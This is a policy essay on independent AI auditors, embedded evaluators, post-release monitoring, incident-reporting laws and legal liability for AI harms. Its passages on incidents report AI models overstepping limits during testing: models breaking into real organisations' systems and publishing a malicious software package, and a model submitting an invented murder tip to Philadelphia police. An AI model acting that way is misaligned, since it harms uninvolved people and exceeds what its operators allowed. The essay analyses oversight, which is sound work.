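A reviewer can also fail by checking the paperwork without testing the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. EU law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its approved file.

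TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

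The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of products. An auditor of the medical chatbot could similarly open ordinary customer accounts and test the live service without telling the developer. This would catch a company that sent its auditor a more careful version than the one patients use.

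### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have often received a finished model shortly before its release, although OpenAI has given some of them earlier versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants reviewers to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and it hopes to provide this service itself.

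In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong, should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy that has a separate partnership to sell Anthropic's models to businesses. That partnership shows that large firms that meet the independence test may be hard to find.

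According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove sensitive material. This mattered three weeks after the announcement, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

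METR could at least say that this had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning and have to rely on its reputation.

That reputation has some basis. In May 2026 METR (2026), chosen by Anthropic, reviewed part of a report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR publicly criticised the evidence as inadequate and wrote that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, but it expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to the criticism.

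OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with the four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than outside review.

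Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

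The fourth organisation, Transluce, has published its terms in unusual detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not "employee-like".

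NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. BSA also cites a lack of standards, but uses it to oppose mandatory audits altogether.

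Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. This removes the fee that corrupted Gujarat's audits, but both organisations still depend on developers for access to the frontier models they exist to study. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. OpenAI could therefore punish a harsh report on the pilot by offering less access for the next assessment. Nothing suggests that it plans to, but a voluntary scheme gives Transluce no protection if it does.

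### Government reviewers and the June 2026 order

Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation partly avoid both problems, because taxpayers fund them and a developer cannot replace them with a friendlier institute. But they too have relied largely on companies' cooperation, and governments have their own reasons to favour or punish a company.

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, American officials wrote a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to frontier models so it can review them before wide release. The government did not publish the framework. In September, 28 advocacy groups from the left and right asked President Trump to release it, accepting that some parts might have to stay secret for national security. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source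 developers and invite the large companies to capture the process. They added that Congress could hardly write a law on reviewing AI without seeing how the administration already did it.

The government could answer most of the complaint by publishing its criteria and procedures and keeping only the test questions secret.

### Ways to make reviewers more independent

Reformers have proposed several ways to supervise private reviewers, and most of the proposals leave the developer in charge of hiring.

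| Remedy | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation, in which an official body checks auditors' competence | The developer | The developer | A competent auditor may still be lenient |
| An overseer of auditors, like the US accounting board | The developer | The developer | Needs legal powers and settled rules to enforce |
| A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | Developers may decline to join |
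| State-licensed verification organisations | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Licensed bodies may compete by being lenient |
| Professional standards first, as in the UK | The developer | The developer | Slow, and voluntary at the start |

Gujarat's experience shows the risk of relying on accreditation alone. Its auditors were already certified and the regulator could disqualify them, but the threat of disqualification had little effect because nobody routinely repeated their measurements.

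The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which BSA admires, goes further. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and its inspectors examine a selection of each accounting firm's audits. These inspections resemble Gujarat's repeat checks, although the inspectors mostly review the auditor's work and do not redo the audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. An AI board could start by checking for conflicts of interest and whether auditors ran the tests they reported, neither of which requires an agreed pass mark.

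The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. Its federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, oversee them, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. The memo recommends supervised private auditors over direct government testing because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. The clearinghouse would be federal too, so it would also need protection from pressure from the president. Because the fees are "opt-in", a developer that expects a bad report could decline to take part unless a law or its customers required it.

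Under the licensing model, a state approves private verification organisations, each with its own plan for assessing developers, and companies choose among them. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Competition might produce better methods than a single official standard, but legal protection makes a certificate more valuable to developers and so makes lenient certifiers more attractive. The state would have to check the certifiers' work and revoke licences, much as Gujarat's regulator should have done.

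Britain chose to move more slowly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats third-party assurance as a young industry that the government wants to grow. The department judged it too early to certify auditors because the technical standards and agreed skills needed for certification were still immature. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and guidance on the information companies should give them. Waiting avoids certifying people in methods that may soon be obsolete, but it also means that careless auditors can ignore the code and stay in business for some years.

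The British approach starts with auditors' conduct, which does not depend on settled test methods. Desai wants auditors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins. But Desai also wants independent checks on the quality of their work, which a voluntary code doesn't provide.

### Objections about cost, secrecy and expertise

Truthful audits cost more than lenient ones. The fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, though the cheaper audits had been of little use. The expense is small for a frontier developer. An audit costing $1 million, about the starting price for moderate assurance, would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois's audit law covers, but a start-up with ten employees could not pay that. Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller firms and leave gaps in the market, so governments would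 have to match the depth of a review to the risk, or subsidise the review.

The objection about confidentiality has some merit because attackers also target reviewers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Embedded assessors reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment. Redaction protects secrets in what they publish, but it also withholds information from readers, as it did from METR's readers in November.

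A review of several companies can compromise by producing both private and public reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the company then approved which of its non-public information METR could use in the public one. A law could also let a regulator see the private reports, so that someone outside the industry could judge whether the redactions were justified.

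Expertise will be harder to supply quickly. Britain had 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, but third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market, and few of them could investigate a frontier model. Reviews also often rely on the same organisations. METR, for example, works inside Anthropic, is assessing OpenAI, partners with AISI and advises the EU's AI Office. If it misjudges something, several reviews could repeat the mistake.

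Money may be less of an obstacle now, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Training reviewers takes longer than raising money, and developers can usually pay them more than reviewing organizations can. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods" to deal with conflicts of interest, which is sensible because assessors may be hoping for a job at the company they assess. For now, a government could reserve the specialists for the few most capable models and let accountants and ordinary software testers check the rest, for example by testing whether a medical chatbot does what its developer advertises.

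## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Regulators can investigate only the problems they hear about. This limits BSA's fifth premise, that companies' own assessments and regulators with the power to investigate protect the public well enough for now. Before a problem reaches regulators, someone has to place the system in a risk tier, which determines how closely it is watched. The developer or its customers also have to log how people use it. Someone must then notice a harm, trace it to the system and report it, so that the developer can correct or withdraw the product. These steps can produce evidence that testing before release cannot, but most of them depend on the developer.

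### Assigning a risk tier

A risk tier needs a criterion, just as an audit does. To decide whether the medical chatbot belongs in the top tier, an official has to settle which harms count, how likely they must be, and whether to judge the chatbot by its developer's intended use or by how people use it.

The EU classifies many AI systems as high-risk based on their purpose, using the list in Annex III. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, which they define by computing power and revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but size is only a rough guide to danger. A start-up that built the medical chatbot on another company's model would not count as a frontier developer, however many patients the chatbot advised. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose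 catastrophic risks in future. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

Developers still assign many tiers themselves. Like the Illinois Act, SB 53 leaves each large frontier developer to set its own danger thresholds. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about those thresholds. In the EU, a developer may decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document its reasoning and show it to authorities who ask, and it cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people.

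A low tier saves the developer money and can make harm harder to detect. If the chatbot's developer describes it as a source of "wellness information" and therefore logs very little, hardly any records will show when it gives out wrong doses, and the lack of recorded harm will appear to justify the low tier. Honest developers can also get the tier wrong. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that most AI risk management standards were designed for narrower systems than today's frontier models.

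Use after release can show that a system was put in the wrong tier. The developer might find, for example, that a fifth of the chatbot's users ask about drug doses, which would be a good reason to move the chatbot to a higher tier. Testers could not have learned this before release, because they choose the questions themselves. Such evidence helps only if someone looks for it and a regulator can overrule a developer that prefers the lower tier.

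### Logging use and noticing harm

Monitoring covers far more conversations than any test. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 questions would almost certainly miss this error. But if people have 100 million conversations with the chatbot a day, the error will occur about 100 times on the first day, and complete logs will contain every case.

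Picking out those cases is much harder. Suppose an automated monitor catches half of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will raise 50 correct flags a day and about 100,000 false ones, so staff will read some 2,000 flagged conversations for each real case they find. The developer could search only conversations about drugs, but it would then miss dangers it hadn't thought of.

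Users sometimes notice a fault before any monitor does. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and people soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that its tests before release and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that none of its release checks had specifically measured flattery. OpenAI learned from the complaints that it needed such a test, which could have caught the fault before release.

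Other faults are hard for users to notice. Someone who had a stroke after the chatbot told them to rest may never connect the two. The logs contain the advice but don't show whether the person followed it or what happened next. They also hold sensitive medical details, so the longer a developer keeps them, the more a thief could steal. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate a wrong dose but not a harm that develops over years.

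A developer's staff may know about a danger before anyone outside does. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators get no such protection, although they may also find such a danger in their work.

### Tracing a harm to a system

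When a hospital reports that a patient took a double dose on a chatbot's advice, the fault may lie in the model, in the developer's standing instructions or in a tool that misread a pharmacy record. The patient may also have misread a correct answer. To find the cause, an investigator needs the conversation and a record of the exact version and settings in use at the time. Asking the chatbot the same question again may not help, because it can answer differently each time and the developer may have changed it since. An investigation can reveal how the model, its tools and the patient fail in combination, which a test of the model alone would miss.

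The EU's rules require developers to investigate serious incidents and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. California's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, so officials could learn of an incident without learning its cause.

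### What developers must report

California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Act take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime under a written plan (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

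| Law | Who reports, and how fast | What counts as an incident | Harms that fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | A fatal wrong answer to one patient; biased decisions; theft of weights that injures nobody |
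| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, within 72 hours | Close to California's definition | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Close to California's definition | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Developers of high-risk systems, within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Near misses; harm from systems not classed as high-risk |

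The three state laws share a template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But lawyers describe New York's definition of catastrophic risk differently. Levi and colleagues give a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, which matches the Act's original text. Davis Wright Tremaine treats the amended version as virtually identical to California's, which has a threshold of more than 50. All three laws exclude harm from information that was already public, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

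Suppose the medical chatbot tells a patient to take a double dose and she dies. None of the state laws would require a report, even from a frontier developer, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody stole the model or lost control of it. The EU's rules for high-risk systems would require a report within ten days, although a developer that sold the chatbot as a medical device would report mainly under medical device law. The EU's definition of a reportable incident also covers some discrimination, so a biased hiring tool could lead to a report if anyone discovered the bias.

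The states will hear about most qualifying incidents only after someone has been hurt. LawAI notes that companies do not have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet caused harm. The main exception is deception by a model, which can qualify without an injury. But the developer has to judge whether the deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not specify how to measure that. Large developers must also send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally to the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

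Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

### What incident data show so far

These laws have not yet produced any published figures. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's list of reports owed to the legislature shows none filed early (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The public cannot obtain the individual reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, but companies' trade secrets may be blacked out, according to the news site CalMatters (2025).

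The January summary will contain only anonymised totals. If it lists no incidents, readers won't know whether developers had none, failed to notice them or decided they did not meet the definition. A higher total the following year would be equally hard to interpret, because it could come from worse systems, more use or better monitoring.

The AI Incident Database, a public database run by a non-profit, has a different weakness because it relies largely on news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. That number depends on what journalists find and consider worth publishing, so it omits most harms that victims don't recognise or companies keep quiet. Nobody has a reliable count of all AI incidents, so the share that reaches the database is unknown.

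Three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show how easily incidents escape notice. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it in that time.

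Fortune (2026) reports that none of the three affected organisations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic contacted them, while CyberScoop reports that two had not. On either account, most of the victims could not have reported the break-ins to a regulator or a database before then, because they did not know about them.

The break-ins occurred during testing before release, but Anthropic found them by searching its records, as a developer would to find harm in ordinary use. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic says the models did not try to conceal what they had done, and a model that did would be harder to find by this method.

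### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had been selling since the previous October, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Anthropic was running an automated process in which the model made up and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

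Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company admitted that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

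Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police. The deadlines in the reporting laws would not have shortened those 72 days, because they start only when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. A developer that rarely checks its logs can therefore meet every deadline and still leave the public uninformed for months. The remaining nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. However, none of the state laws would have required a report, because the tip injured nobody and created no catastrophic risk.

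The police had little chance of tracing the tip themselves, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty. Their website treated the tip as spam, but they have not explained why. The spam filter, rather than Anthropic's monitoring, limited the damage. Without it, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The company also cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until its monitoring could reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, which blocks a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. That safeguard would probably not have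 stopped the tip, because this process was supposed to use the internet. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every disclosed case in its own tests. These results are reassuring about those cases but provide little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

The public learned of the tip because Anthropic chose to publish it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also described models that exploited software flaws and got round restrictions on data. Anthropic wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders can't easily check this because it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. Other companies may be less forthcoming. According to a press report that Bot Mutiny relays, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into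 three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

### Harms that leave no visible trace

Someone eventually found the false tip because it was a single event with a date and a record. An investigator can detect some harms only by comparing many people, none of whom has anything unusual to report.

Suppose software that ranks job applicants recommends 300 of 1,000 men for interview and 240 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The rejected women get the same email as the rejected men, so they have no reason to suspect bias. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 times, so a vendor that pools the results has good evidence of a problem. But an employer that sees only 50 men and 50 women, and interviews 15 and 12 of them, cannot distinguish the gap from chance. The vendor can compare the results only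 if it knows each applicant's sex, which it may prefer not to collect. A reviewer could look for this bias before release by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which would be better than waiting for complaints.

Gradual dependence on an AI system is harder to detect at any stage. Some of the medical chatbot's users may slowly stop seeing a doctor, even though every answer they get is reasonable. The developer would see in the logs that they were using the chatbot more often, and might take this as a sign of success. To find the harm, researchers would have to follow these users and a similar group of non-users for years. A review lasting a few weeks before launch would be too short for that, and incident reporting would miss the harm because there would be no single event to report.

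### Correction, withdrawal and recall

A developer that runs a system on its own servers can correct a fault quickly. It might tighten the chatbot's dose filter in an afternoon, restore last month's version or switch the service off, and every user would get the change at once. A carmaker, by contrast, has to find the owners of recalled cars and persuade them to visit a garage. A quick fix can still create new faults. If the stricter filter blocks correct advice about insulin, diabetic patients may be harmed, so the developer needs to test the fix and monitor its effects.

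Correcting the system does not undo harm it has already done, such as a patient's death from an overdose. An organisation can change a stolen password, but the thief still knows what was in the files it protected. Similarly, instructions for making a weapon cannot be recalled once someone has saved them. Oversight after release can still protect later victims of these harms. It is most useful when the first incident is small and others would follow, and much less useful when the first incident could kill thousands.

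Open-weight models are the hardest to correct because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. If the medical chatbot's developer released it this way and later found that the chatbot recommended dangerous doses, the developer could take down the download page and publish a corrected version. It could not switch off the copies people already had, because those copies run without any connection to the developer. It also would not know everyone who had a copy, since people can pass copies on. Some users would have retrained the model, perhaps removing its safeguards, and republished it under another name.

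The earlier steps of monitoring also work badly for these models. The developer receives no logs from other people's computers, so it cannot count dangerous answers or search past conversations. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep logs and report problems, but someone who uses a copy to commit crimes has no reason to.

Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA in this way in 2023. In February it offered the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

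Open weights let independent researchers inspect a model without asking its developer for access. The researchers may find faults that the developer would have kept private, and they can then warn users and publish a fix. A hospital would probably install the fix, but someone who wanted the dangerous behaviour could keep using the old copy.

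## Enforcement and liability without an agreed standard

After a harm comes to light, someone has to decide whether the developer was at fault. BSA's plan depends on this step, since regulators would request and judge a company's documents after a possible violation. A court can reach a verdict without a technical standard, and defenders of acting after harm can point out that courts judged new machines and medicines long before committees wrote standards for them. But a court still needs a criterion, and missing standards make some legal criteria vague and some cases hard to win.

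### Five legal routes

Suppose the medical chatbot tells a man with sudden weakness in one arm to lie down and rest. By the time he reaches hospital, a stroke has left him disabled. American law offers at least five ways to take legal action against the developer. Agencies and state attorneys general mostly use the first two, and injured people mostly use negligence and product defect.

| Route | Criterion | Question in the stroke case | Effect of missing standards |
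|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The firm's own claims, as a reasonable customer would understand them | Does the chatbot recognise 95 per cent of emergencies, as advertised? | Small, if the claim is specific |
| Unfairness | Whether a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh | Does the help that other users get outweigh the missed strokes? | Moderate, because the agency has to do the weighing itself |
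| Negligence | The standard of care, meaning the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable actor | Would a careful developer have found and fixed the weakness on strokes? | Large, because custom and published standards are the usual evidence |
| Product defect | Whether a safer design was feasible, or whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Could the developer have added a check for stroke symptoms at reasonable cost? | Moderate, because rival products can serve as a comparison |
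| Breach of a specific statute | The text of the statute | Did the developer have the emergency procedure that the law demands? | Small if the text is precise, large if it only says "reasonable" |

A court can manage without a pass mark because it has less to decide than an auditor, who has to judge how the chatbot will behave in millions of future conversations. The court has one conversation, a medical record and an injury of known extent, and it only has to decide whether the developer should have prevented this failure.

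Legislatures can narrow the question further. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to publish details of it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A judge can tell without expert help whether a company has a protocol, but may need it to decide whether the protocol is adequate.

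### Judging a company by its own advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a case of this kind against Workado, an Arizona company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports that independent testing found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose content, close to what guessing would achieve if half the samples were AI-written. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

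The FTC announced the complaint and a proposed settlement in April 2025 and approved the final order 3-0 that August. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years.

The gap between the 98 percent accuracy Workado claimed and the 53 percent found in testing was clear without an agreed standard for AI detectors. Finding it did require a test, but an outside reviewer could have run the same test before Workado sold any subscriptions. The case therefore counts against BSA's first premise as much as it supports acting after release.

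Deception law, like Illinois's audit law, gives sellers a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to catch a seller who calls a detector "advanced" than one who claims 98 per cent accuracy. A product can also be dangerous even if no one has lied about it.

### Unfairness and the FTC's change of course

The ban on unfair practices can cover harms that involve no false claim. In December 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and of failing to take reasonable steps such as testing its accuracy. Staff had followed people around shops, searched them or called the police. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years. The agency did not have to decide what error rate would be acceptable, because it had evidence that customers had been injured and that the company had hardly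 checked the technology.

The outcome was different in a case without injured customers. In September 2024 the FTC sued Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, alleging that the company had acted unfairly and given users the means to produce fake reviews. The agency later set aside its order against Rytr. The agency found no evidence that anyone had created and used false reviews, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026). It reasoned that the law does not ban a product "merely because someone might use it to deceive someone else".

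Politics also contributed to the reversal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes it as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which required the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Developers who had studied the 2024 order to learn what the law required could no longer rely on it.

According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC had by August 2026 taken a "dual approach" in which it pursued false statements about AI products but had cut back on cases about what the products can do. DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. One would expect this pattern from an agency that wants cases it can win without a technical standard, although the FTC's stated reason for cutting back was the burden on innovation.

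On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

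A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not allege wrongdoing. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may again compare what the companies said with what they did. That would avoid the question of how securely a developer must isolate a model during testing, for which there is no agreed standard. But it would address some of the harm poorly, because the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models broke into during tests were not necessarily Anthropic's customers and may never have read its advertising.

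State governments can also use consumer protection law. A multistate investigation of OpenAI over possible harm to users became public in June 2026, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). On the day of the FTC's subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

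### The standard of care

Negligence depends more than the other four routes on what others in the industry do. American courts look at custom and published standards to decide how a reasonable developer would have behaved. Whether a developer followed them is evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but it is not conclusive.

The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, their crews would have heard storm warnings, but most tug owners did not yet supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable anyway, because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court can therefore hold a company liable for a practice that no standard forbids and that nearly all its competitors follow.

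Judges and juries do not often go that far, and it is easier for them to do so with a cheap radio than with a language model. The stroke patient's lawyer wants to show that the developer tested with too few stroke cases. Without a standard or a firm custom, the lawyer has to hire an expert to say how many would have been enough, and the developer will hire another to say that nobody in the industry tests more. If all the developers skip the same test, custom helps to protect them all. The person harmed first usually has to prove carelessness, so missing standards weaken lawsuits as well as audits.

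Without an agreed standard, a court can still look to NIST's voluntary framework and ISO/IEC 42001 for the procedures that careful companies follow. If a developer departed from its own published safety framework, that may count against it, and earlier incident reports can show that it knew of the danger. But these documents don't give a jury a standard for deciding whether recognising 80 per cent of strokes was good enough.

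The lack of a standard also hurts careful developers. Suppose the chatbot's developer learns a week before launch that it misses one stroke in five. Another three months of work might halve that rate, but in the meantime people who could have used the chatbot for other emergencies would go without it. Without a published standard to give some idea of what a court would accept, the developer's lawyers can only guess, and juries in different states may give opposite answers.

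Those juries will also know that the harm occurred. In their 1995 experiment *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people evidence about whether a city should protect a riverside property against flooding. Three quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify more precautions. A majority of those who heard parallel evidence after a flood found that forgoing those precautions was negligent. A version of the experiment designed to reduce this effect made no significant difference. A developer can therefore make a defensible choice about a rare failure and still lose in court if that failure later harms someone.

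### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk with invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and other families later sued too. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) lists the families' claims as negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability, which together cover nearly every route in the table.

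In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the Garcia case proceed, although there was no agreed standard for companion chatbots. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Even without a standard, a jury could have considered whether a safer design was available.

No jury decided Garcia's case, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four others. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. The settlements may have been the best result for the families, but they left later developers with almost no guidance. A verdict would at least have shown which design choices one jury thought unreasonable.

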